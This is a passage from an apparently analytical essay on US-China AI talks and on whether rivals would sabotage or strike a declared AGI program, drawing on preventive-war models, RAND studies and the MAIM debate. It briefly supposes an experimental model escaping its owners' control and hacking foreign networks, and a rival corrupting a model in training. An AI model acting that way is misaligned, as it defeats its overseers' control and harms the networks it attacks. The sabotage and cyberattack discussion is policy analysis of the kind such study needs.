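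If the channel works, it could keep an accident from looking like an attack. For example, one government could warn the other that an experimental model had escaped its owners' control and was breaking into foreign networks. But neither government has to disclose what it is building or why, so the channel would do little to settle a rival's doubts about a crash program.

The governments also disagree about where talks should lead. On September 28 the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was ready to continue the dialogue and emphasized the central role of the United Nations in governing AI (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed dialogue but said that it must not "drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident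 channel*, 2026). An American could suspect that China wants UN rules to slow the leader down, while a Chinese official could conclude that the United States refuses them because it intends to stay ahead.

Trump strengthened the second suspicion. At the summit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By October 2 he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). But he did not cancel the dialogue, and his Treasury secretary kept preparing for it. Beijing had to decide whether the president or the secretary better represented American policy. If Yarhi-Milo's findings apply to Xi, he would have relied mostly on his own impression of Trump, whom he had already met twice that year.

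### One technology with two names

The two governments don't even use the same name for their dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council announcing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. According to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" his choice and "attaches importance" to it, and Chinese state media continued to write "artificial intelligence".

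Since the official American term covers all AI, the dialogue is about AI in general, not specifically superintelligence in the technical sense. When Bessent says that SI must not act alone in major military actions, that includes targeting software that armies could use today. A listener who took the term in its technical sense would think the rule was only about machines that do not yet exist.

The change also makes American announcements less informative. Suppose an analyst in Beijing sees a 10 percent chance that Washington is planning a state program to build superintelligence in the technical sense. Before the change, the analyst might have expected a major presidential speech on AI to mention superintelligence with probability 0.5 if such a program was coming and 0.1 if not. These numbers are invented. A speech that used the word would have raised the analyst's estimate from 10 percent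 to about 36 percent:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.05 / 0.14 ≈ 0.36

After the change, nearly every American speech about AI uses the term. If the probabilities are now 0.95 and 0.9, the estimate barely moves:

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.095 / 0.905 ≈ 0.10

An analyst who had not heard about the change would still apply the old probabilities and be alarmed by a speech about office software. That mistake is unlikely in Beijing, where the foreign ministry has commented on the term. The more likely problem is that the term would no longer serve as a warning, because a "national Super Intelligence program" announced by Washington could mean anything from buying chatbots for civil servants to a crash program. Chinese analysts would have to ignore the name and look at the program's budget, its technical goal and the agency in charge. American officials would find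 it harder to announce a modest program in words that nobody could misread.

### What happened in November

Both governments had said the next round of the dialogue would take place in November. On October 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible Chinese authorities, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Bessent said on November 10 that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

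Trump and Xi did meet there on November 19 and discussed AI. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. Neither Bessent's account of the trip nor the report by the state news agency Xinhua mentions one.

Bessent's and Xinhua's accounts differ on what the leaders agreed. Bessent told CNBC that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's Asian trip. In the interview he referred both to "any military decisions" and to the launch of a "major military operation", which would cover far fewer cases. Xinhua's account (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*) says Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military decisions. It also says that Xi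 spoke of artificial intelligence, while Trump spoke of cooperation on "super intelligence".

Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement. In the same interview, he said American labs had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said cyberattackers were using. This presents the lead to Americans as protection, but a Chinese official could conclude that Washington considers itself safe only while China stays behind, and could cite that week's chip restrictions as proof that it meant to keep China there.

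## When a rival would gain from preventive action

A Chinese official who believed that Washington felt safe only while China stayed behind would still need a reason to act, because sabotage is risky and a war between nuclear powers could ruin both. Fighting destroys part of what the two sides want, so both would nearly always prefer some settlement. Governments sometimes fail to reach one, and the explanation that best fits an AGI program is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength.

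### Fearon's model of preventive war

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), described the problem with a simple model 30 years before he wrote about AGI. State A is rising and state B is not. In each period A demands a share of whatever they are disputing, such as territory or influence, and B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war gets everything from then on. B attacks in the first period if:

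δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

A's chance of winning a war is p₁ in the first period and p₂ from the second period onward. The cost of war to B is c_B. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of benefit that arrives one period later. A patient state has a δ close to 1.

Once the state running the program is stronger, it will demand as much as its rival will give up without fighting, and the rival knows this in advance. The most the state can do to prevent an attack is to let the rival have everything in dispute until then. The rival will attack if it expects to do better by fighting now than by having everything now and very little later. The state would promise to demand less later, but nobody could make it keep the promise.

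An example with invented numbers shows why both the size and the speed of the shift matter. The disputed benefits are worth 1 in each period and δ is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. War reduces B's payoff by 0.5. If A's chance of winning is about to jump from 0.5 to 0.9, fighting now is worth 4.5 to B (0.5 × 10 − 0.5). Waiting would bring B at most 1 in the first period and 0.05 in each later one, for a total value of 1.45 today, so B attacks. If A's chance rose only to 0.55, waiting could be worth 4.6 to B, and the two could reach a deal.

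Suppose instead that A's chance of winning a war rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.05 per period. A can keep the peace by giving B a larger share of the benefits than B's current strength would justify. B would get 90 percent in the first period and a little less each time, down to 55 percent in the eighth, the last before A reaches full strength. The total shift is as large as the jump that caused a war, but A has time to compensate B for it.

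In this model both states know everything about each other, including that neither wants a war for its own sake. Fearon emphasizes that B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to invade later. This weakens one defense against the argument in five links, because the rival does not have to believe that the program is a bid for dominance. Even if the builder proved that it started the program purely for protection, the rival could still expect much harder bargaining over Taiwan or trade after the program succeeded.

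Fearon's historical example is Germany's fear of Russia in 1914. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which Austrian leaders feared would destabilize their empire. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that there was no point in offering it. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

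B has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept larger demands, A's new strength would gain A nothing and B would have no reason to attack now. A secure second strike comes close to solving this problem for vital interests, because even a much stronger state can't be sure that a nuclear-armed rival would give way. In the 1995 model's terms, Fearon's doubts about AGI amount to the view that p₂ would be hardly any higher than p₁. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, uses the same theory but argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence. People who accept the theory can still disagree about the danger, because it doesn't settle how much power AGI would confer.

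### How large a shift is too large?

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. State 1 is temporarily weak and expects to grow stronger, while state 2 can fight now. No bargain can keep the peace if:

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each state could secure by fighting in period t. B is now the total value of everything the two states have to divide, now and in the future, rather than a state. The left side measures how much the rising state gains in strength from one period to the next, and the right side measures what the two states save by not fighting. When the left side is larger, the rising state cannot credibly offer its rival enough to make waiting worthwhile.

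For very patient states, Powell's condition for preventive war reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the stronger state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys 20 percent, that chance has to rise by more than 25 percentage points to make an attack worthwhile. If war destroys half, no shift is large enough, because the chance cannot rise by more than 100 points.

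By this measure, it is hard to see how an all-out nuclear war could be a rational way to stop an AGI program. A limited strike is different because it carries only a risk of nuclear war. Sabotage destroys so little that a small shift in power might justify it, with a threshold of about two percentage points at d = 0.02. This comparison is rough because fighting settles the matter for good in Powell's model, while sabotage would probably only delay a program.

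The same mechanism can produce a preemptive attack. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and if striking first is a big enough advantage, giving the opponent that chance amounts to a sudden shift in power. Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until July. He thinks preventive motives are more common and quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

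States can also quarrel over things that are themselves sources of power, as they did over Czechoslovakia at Munich. Advanced chips may now be one of these things. A state that lets its rival buy more of them has to bargain with a stronger rival later. According to Powell, such concessions need not lead to war if each one shifts power only slightly. War becomes likely when a single concession shifts power a lot, for example by giving a country control of a mountain pass. An agreement on chip sales would be harder to reach if one more shipment might take the buyer to AGI than if each shipment improved its AI slightly.

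The political scientist Jack Levy similarly observes that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke preventive war when they cross an important military threshold. His clearest example is the acquisition of nuclear weapons. Experts do not agree on such a threshold for AGI, so a rival might not know when to act, or might think it was already too late. A declared program could supply a threshold by naming a goal and a target date. Even if the date meant little technically, it would give a worried government an estimate of how long it had to act.

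Powell adds a reason to fight that does not depend on broken promises. A state may find that building the forces to deter an opponent indefinitely costs more than trying once to remove the threat. A crash program costing hundreds of billions of dollars could put a poorer rival in this position, especially if the rival expected each generation of AI to cost more than the last.

### When the rival is unsure whether a program exists

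In Fearon's model, a state's power grows without the state choosing it. But a government chooses to start a crash program, and a rival may be able to deter it. In 2014, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro built a model in which a state chooses whether to invest in military power. The investment makes the state stronger only after a delay, during which its opponent can attack.

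Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that if a rival can fully observe a state's investment in changing the balance of power, the commitment problem never leads to war, because the state expects an attack and does not invest. War requires uncertainty about the shift in power. A state that wants to change the balance therefore has a reason to keep its work secret or ambiguous. Iran, for example, has always described its nuclear program as peaceful, as it would whether or not that was true.

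Suppose a strike would harm the rival by 20 units, a completed program would harm it by 50, and the strike would certainly stop the program. If the rival could see the program, it would attack, so a sensible government would never start one. An unsure rival would attack if it thought the chance that a program existed was above 40 percent (20/50). So it would sometimes attack a country that had no program and leave alone a country that had one. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over weapons programs that turned out not to exist. David Lake, whose account of that war Debs and Monteiro had challenged, wrote in a response on the blog Duck of Minerva that their model makes preventive war more likely when war is less damaging and when the attacker is less certain about the other side's program.

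A public declaration would remove the doubt about whether an AGI program existed, which on this theory ought to make war less likely. But if a government openly went ahead, its rival could infer that the government did not expect an attack, perhaps because it thought nobody would dare strike a nuclear power or that the program could survive a strike. The rival would still be unsure how close the program was to success, or whether the government had built a second, hidden site. The theory is therefore a stronger argument against a secret program than a reason to feel safe about a declared one.

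### A worked example of the decision to act

A simple formula can combine these considerations. Suppose a rival acts if:

e × d × x × V > c

Here e is the share of the danger that the action would remove, and d is the chance that the program will bring a decisive advantage (Powell uses d differently). The chance that the builder would use that advantage against the rival is x, and V is the rival's loss if it did. The rival's loss from acting is c, which includes the risk of retaliation. All the numbers below are invented. V is 100, x is 0.4, and an announcement raises d from 0.2 to 0.3.

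| | Covert sabotage | Military strike |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the danger removed (e) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cost of acting (c) | 2 | 20 |
| Expected benefit before the announcement | 1.6 | 4 |
| Expected benefit after the announcement | 2.4 | 6 |
| Worth doing after the announcement? | Yes | No |

The announcement makes sabotage worthwhile, but the rival would still lose far more from a military strike than it would gain. Even if the rival became certain that the program would bring a decisive advantage, its gain from a strike would be exactly 20, which would only equal its losses. To want a strike, the rival would also have to become more convinced that the builder would use that advantage against it.

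The announcement matters here because the rival's estimate of d was already close to 0.25, the level above which sabotage becomes worthwhile. A rival whose estimate rose from 0.05 to 0.1 would still do nothing. One that started at 0.3 would have a reason to sabotage the private labs before any government announcement, which is roughly what the Harris brothers expect. Whether a declaration is dangerous therefore depends on what rivals already believe, which outsiders know very little about.

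An announcement could change the other numbers as well. A state program would probably be better guarded than a private company, and if sabotage removed 15 percent of the danger instead of 20, its benefit after the announcement would fall to 1.8, less than its cost. Sabotaging a government's flagship program might also bring harsher retaliation. Suppose that 1 of the 2 units of cost comes from a 5 percent chance of a response that would do the rival 20 units of harm. Doubling that chance would raise the total cost to 3, more than the benefit of sabotage. Aggressive language in the announcement could instead make sabotage more attractive, by making the rival think the builder was more likely to use its advantage. If x rose to 0.5, the benefit of sabotage would be 3.

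The formula understates the case for preventive action because it leaves out what else could change during a delay. A rival that delayed a program by a year might use the time to catch up or to protect its submarines. But the formula also overstates the case for action because it compares acting only with doing nothing, and a rival usually has other choices.

### The RAND study of preventive attack

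The most direct study of this question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), which examines whether a state might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for itself or deny them to a rival. Burdette and Demelash take a political rather than technical approach. They assume that rapid progress toward AGI continues, set out the variables that affect the risk of preventive war, and apply them to three scenarios.

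The study uses four variables, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025): the nature of the expected shift in power, how well different preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is. Conflict here includes both war and excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger. The variables correspond fairly closely to the terms of the formula: the first to d and V, the second to e, the third to c, and the fourth to x.

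Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Leaders would feel the most pressure to attack if they expected AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expected change to be rapid and the first state to adopt AGI to keep its lead. They would need to hold several of these beliefs at once, and also to think that they could use force without starting the general war they wanted to avoid.

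Slow adoption would reduce the danger of preventive action. A state that was behind could expect to catch up if armies and businesses needed years to put AGI to use, but not if AI systems improved themselves and changed the military balance within months. These two cases correspond to the gradual and sudden shifts in Fearon's model.

The study's other main finding is that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. In terms of the formula, this may be because a government that is behind before AGI exists has to act on a forecast about an unproven technology. A state that already had AGI would know what it could do, and might use it to reduce the cost of an attack and make it more effective. Suppose the leader sees an 80 percent chance that a rival will soon match it, and that its AGI has raised the effectiveness of a strike to 0.9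 and cut the cost to 15. With x and V unchanged, the strike is worth 28.8, almost twice its cost. This example depends on AGI bringing such military abilities, which Fearon doubts.

If the greater risk of attack comes after a declared program succeeds, the more likely attacker is the country that built AGI, even though much of the worry about such a program is that China would attack the United States to stop it. A rival could foresee this and would then have more reason to act early. The Harris brothers' plan would strengthen the rival's fear of being attacked, because it calls for actively delaying China's progress from the start.

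The published RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion in slightly different terms. In the working paper, preventive "war" is more likely to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. The published abstract refers instead to preventive "attacks", and its three scenarios concern military action in general. The new wording covers a single strike on a data center that leads to no wider fighting. Both versions apply the low estimate to war, so the study does not show that limited strikes or sabotage are unlikely.

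Clark argues that if belief in AGI's power makes leaders more willing to attack, advisers who explain that power to them could increase the danger. Keeping leaders ignorant is not much of a solution, because if the technology worked they would find out anyway, perhaps suddenly and with little time to think.

Burdette and Demelash suggest making attacks less effective, for example by spreading AI development over several protected data centers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, and it identifies the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as a source of danger. In the worked example, halving the effectiveness of sabotage would cut its benefit to 1.2 and make it pointless. But protecting data centers takes time, and a rival that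 saw the work begin might attack before it was finished.

### What games and exercises add

No state has yet had to decide whether to attack an AGI program, so some researchers have asked people to role-play that decision. The results support Burdette and Demelash's claim that beliefs are important, but their support for the claim about who attacks is less clear.

In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the future of AI, players represent technology companies and governments such as China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers said this concern had been growing over time. Such attacks are meant to prevent a monopoly, and Burdette and Demelash consider that kind less likely. But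 players know that transformative AI is probably coming, and nobody dies if they choose badly. Real leaders would be less sure of the benefit of attacking and much more afraid of the consequences. The game is better evidence that people find the logic of preventive attack persuasive than of how often governments would act on it.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give the first state an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought was available, which depended on how they defined AGI. Two advisers who defined AGI differently could therefore read the same intelligence report and disagree about whether the president had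 days or years to decide, and the one who thought it was days would also want to skip the procedures that might catch a mistake.

Formal game theory gives a gloomier picture of sabotage than Burdette and Demelash give of war. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. The two would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does, so both do. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the possibility of preemptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse.

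Repeated play usually makes cooperation easier, because each side can punish the other's cheating in the next round. Fearon's 1995 article suggests why it might not help in an AGI race. He compares states that fear a surprise attack to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. A dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. If losing the race to AGI meant losing all future influence, the threat of later punishment would not be credible either. If the loser kept a secure nuclear force, it could still punish the winner, and cooperation would be easier than the RAND model implies.

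### How the rival's alternatives change the decision

A rival that expects to catch up has less to lose by waiting. If it thinks it could match the program soon enough to avoid half the loss, V falls to 50 in the worked example, and the benefit of sabotage after the announcement drops from 2.4 to 1.2. The sensible response would be to speed up its own research. RAND has published a mathematical model of that choice, in which states weigh the perceived benefits of moving first against risks such as losing control of AGI or starting a great-power conflict.

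China is the most obvious rival, and its response to AlphaGo and reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips both suggest that it would try to compete. But a state with AGI that wanted to preserve its monopoly would have most reason to attack a rival that could catch up. China might therefore have little reason to strike first but good reason to fear a later attack. American chip restrictions may prolong an American lead, but they also make catching up look less likely, which raises the value of sabotage.

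A rival that can steal the technology may even want the program to succeed. Sabotage would destroy something the rival hoped to use, and might expose the spies and software that gave it access. If the Harris brothers are right about Chinese spying on American labs, China may already have an easier option than attacking.

A well-run crash program would try to prevent theft. Suppose theft would spare the rival 60 percent of its loss. V is then 40, and sabotage after the announcement is worth only 0.96. If tighter security reduced the saving to 10 percent, V would be 90 and sabotage would be worth 2.16, slightly more than it costs. Good security could therefore lead a rival that would have stolen the model to sabotage the program instead, unless the same measures also made sabotage harder. Theft would not fully substitute for building AGI, because a country with a stolen model would still need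 enough chips to run it, and its copy would soon be out of date if the original kept improving.

Russia may be unable to keep up or to steal enough to matter. President Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world" (quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Resilience, Peace and Security*, 2018). Taken literally, this implies a huge loss for a country that finishes third. Waiting would not reduce that loss, so under the formula such a country would have the strongest motive for sabotage. But Putin made the remark long before today's AI systems existed, so it is poor evidence of what Russia would do now.

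Russia also has reasons to hold back that a weaker state would lack. Its nuclear forces are among the hardest to disarm, so it could decide that even a foreign superintelligence would not threaten its survival. And if both the United States and China were building AGI, sabotaging one program might help the other win. If each program posed half of the danger, the benefit of attacking only the American one would fall from 2.4 to 1.2. Russia might accept that result if it trusted China more than the United States. It could also seek a share of China's technology, but it would then depend on a neighbor that was growing stronger and could not promise to be generous later.

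## Sabotage and military strikes as responses

A government could respond to a foreign AGI program with covert sabotage or a military strike. It could also steal the technology or cut off the program's supplies. These options differ in how long they would delay the program, how easily the government could deny responsibility, and how the other side would probably retaliate.

### Five kinds of response

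Espionage would not delay a program, but it could shrink the program's lead. A rival that copied a finished model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would get for very little money what the builder had spent billions on. Wildeford and Delaney think in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China could very likely steal an American model now if it wanted to. Governments expect one another to spy, so retaliation rarely goes beyond expulsions and criminal charges. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that intelligence agencies hardly need an excuse to watch foreign AI work, because their job is to spy on rivals even when little is at stake.

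Covert interference includes tampering by insiders and physical damage that nobody can trace to a government. One incident might delay a program by weeks, or by months if it ruined equipment that was slow to replace. A rival could easily deny one incident, but after several unexplained accidents at its most important research site, a government would probably conclude that they were sabotage. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a rival could also corrupt a model during training, or just claim that it had. Even a false claim could do some damage, because the builder might then be afraid to use the model for military work.

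Cyberattacks could reach a program from abroad, but they might not delay it for long. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Malware can also damage machines physically, but even Stuxnet, the best-known case, probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied and has many different operators, who could cut the power once they noticed an attack. Abecassis therefore expects a slowdown at most. His employer wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so he has no obvious reason to play down what sabotage could achieve.

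Restricting supplies is slower and mostly legal. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. American export controls already limit China's access to chips, and China could withhold the refined rare earths that many manufacturers need. A government can't hide an export ban, but the likely retaliation is another export ban. A blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would do far more harm to an American program, but it would also be an act of war.

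A military strike could destroy buildings and chips that take months or years to replace. A missile attack on the United States would be almost impossible to deny and would carry the highest risk of retaliation. It might also leave too many targets intact. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But a crash program that gathered its best chips at one or two sites would give an attacker far fewer targets to hit.

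Nobody has tried most of these responses against a state AGI program, so the entries in this table are rough judgments.

| Response | Likely delay | Deniability | Risk of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | None, though it narrows the lead | High | Low |
| Covert interference | Weeks to months | High at first, lower with repetition | Moderate |
| Cyberattack | Days to months | Moderate | Moderate, or high if damage spreads |
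| Supply pressure | Months to years, once stocks run out | Low | Mostly economic |
| Strike on data centers | Months or longer at the sites hit | Very low | Very high |

### How AI is changing cyberattacks

The entry for cyberattacks may become outdated first. Until recently, cyberattacks achieved less than many experts had predicted. Russian cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and CNAS (2025), a Washington research organization, sees this as a sign of how much preparation such attacks need. A sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which makes it hard to coordinate with a military campaign.

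*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) gives three reasons why cyber weapons have rarely had broad and lasting effects: attackers couldn't confidently predict what their operations would do, secrecy rules hindered them, and they had too few experts. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to make cyberattack a much more powerful strategic tool, mainly by relieving the shortage of experts.

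There is already evidence that the shortage is easing. An earlier RAND study found that help from AI made no statistically significant difference to people attempting offensive cyber tasks. But Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that the AI available by April 2026 had made offensive cyber abilities much more widely accessible, even to people without special expertise. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China either has models with comparable cyber capabilities or will have them in slightly less than a year.

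A rival with strong AI models could attack more of a program's systems at once and keep going for longer. The builder would also have strong AI and could use it to find and fix weaknesses first. But the number of attackers might grow faster than their ability to predict the effects of their attacks. A rival trying to interrupt one training run might then black out a region, and the builder would have to decide how to respond without knowing that the blackout was a mistake.

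### Iran's attack on Amazon's data centers

The first real evidence about strikes came from the Persian Gulf, where Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, counts this as the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure. Kahn (2026) reported that the outages affected banking and payments.

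A few drones can put a large commercial site out of use for at least half a year. Amazon announced in September that it could not restore data held only in one of the three zones in its UAE region, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The company told customers to move elsewhere and gave no date for recovery.

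But Amazon as a whole kept running, and it plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Customers with copies of their data in other regions could keep operating from those regions. The builders of an AGI would surely keep copies of their model too, so a strike would destroy machines and delay the work but probably wouldn't destroy the model. However, they couldn't easily move a training run that needed most of the country's best chips, so a concentrated crash program would be more vulnerable than Amazon was in that respect.

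The attack is much weaker evidence about whether China would strike the United States. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes it as part of a barrage that Iran fired at several Gulf states the day after American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader. Iran was already at war, neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, and Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building AGI. The attack does weaken one objection to strikes. Wildeford and Delaney had written that the world regards missile attacks on data centers as unacceptable, but Iran no longer does, at least in wartime.

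### What MAIM proposes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage and military strikes could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a superintelligence in one state's hands would threaten every other state's survival, because that state could use it to dominate the others or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeded. AI projects are also easy to damage, because they depend on huge, visible data centers and most labs have poor security.

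This is why they object to a Manhattan Project for AGI. They argue that its supporters assume rivals would accept either permanent inferiority or the risk of a catastrophe, when rivals would more likely try to stop the project. A project meant to secure the United States could therefore provoke hostile countermeasures before it had produced anything.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a standoff in which no state makes an open bid for dominance because each knows that its rivals would sabotage it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that this will become the default as governments recognize the danger, but argues that they would have to maintain it. Governments should agree on an escalation ladder that begins with mild, covert responses, so that a small act of sabotage does not look like the start of a war. They should also build data centers far from cities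 and let rivals see enough of the work inside to tell a dangerous project from a consumer service. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that the protection itself looks like an escalation.

MAIM is both a forecast that rivals would sabotage a crash program and a recommendation to build a system around that threat. A person could accept the forecast and still think the recommendation reckless. Critics have complained that the original paper did not separate the two, and one defender, replying to Wildeford and Delaney online, conceded that it could have been clearer.

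The name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work:

- Everyone knew which act would trigger retaliation.
- The victim could see an attack coming.
- The victim would know who had launched it.
- Enough weapons would survive to retaliate.
- The retaliation would almost certainly succeed.
- Governments were unlikely to lose control of their weapons.
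- Both sides understood all of this.

They think AI clearly lacks four of these features: the obvious trigger, the visibility, the known attacker and the shared understanding. They are unsure about the other three. Mazarr goes further and argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to do so.

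Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM should not have to meet the standards of MAD, because its purpose is to stop a project, not to avenge an attack. They argue that sabotage can stop a project whether or not anyone knows who was responsible. They are right that MAIM doesn't need retaliation, but their argument about attribution is weaker, because they also want early, mild sabotage to warn the builder that worse will follow. An anonymous attack can't convey that warning, and the builder might blame the wrong country.

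### Would the threat stop a determined government?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that MAIM would deter anyone. A government that gives in to the threat has to halt its program, which is about as bad as losing it to sabotage, so it might as well go ahead and hope the sabotage fails.

As an invented example, suppose success is worth 100 units to the builder, and the program costs 10 units and has a 30 percent chance of succeeding. Without sabotage, the program's expected value is 20 units (0.3 × 100 − 10). If sabotage halves the chance of success, the expected value is still 5 units, and a government that cared only about the average result would continue. To deter it, the rival would have to push the chance of success below 10 percent or threaten something else the builder values.

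Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which means preventing a rival from succeeding, from deterrence by punishment, which means threatening to retaliate. Abecassis thinks sabotage would probably fail as denial because it would only delay the program. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress at a slower pace. He had not yet seen an exercise in which spying, cyberattacks or even strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small. If denial fails, a rival would have to threaten punishment, perhaps by attacking things unrelated to AI, and this is far more likely to lead to war.

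Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can be useful without stopping a program. A builder that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. In the example, the program would no longer be worth running if protection raised its cost from 10 units to 16 and the chance of success stayed at 15 percent. But effective protection would also restore some of the lost chance of success. If that chance rose to 25 percent, the program would be worth 9 units and the government would go ahead.

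They also argue that a builder who continued through several rounds of sabotage would have confirmed its hostile intentions. This is doubtful, because a government that started a program out of fear would probably be more afraid after an attack, and Abecassis expects states to be extraordinarily motivated if they believe a rival could reach AGI first. On both points, the result depends on whether the saboteur would also limit its own program. Delaney thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown, which would make it easier for Washington to stop. If China sabotaged the American program while pressing on with its own, Washington would have strong reason to continue.

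How much delay a rival needs also depends on how fast AI is improving. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States, a lead that might never bring dominance. Defenders of MAIM worry about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely. If that made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would contain five years of progress at today's speed. A rival might then accept a large risk to gain a few months' delay, provided the delay came in time.

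### What would trigger an attack?

A government that relies on the threat of sabotage has to notice when a foreign project becomes dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), thinks the difficulty of doing so is the plan's greatest weakness. New algorithms may matter as much as chips and buildings, but they are harder to watch. Following work spread over a dozen labs takes many spies, and a sudden advance could be over before they reported it. He also points out that monitoring a lab requires much the same access as stealing from it, so the lab's government could not safely tolerate even a spy who was there only to maintain deterrence.

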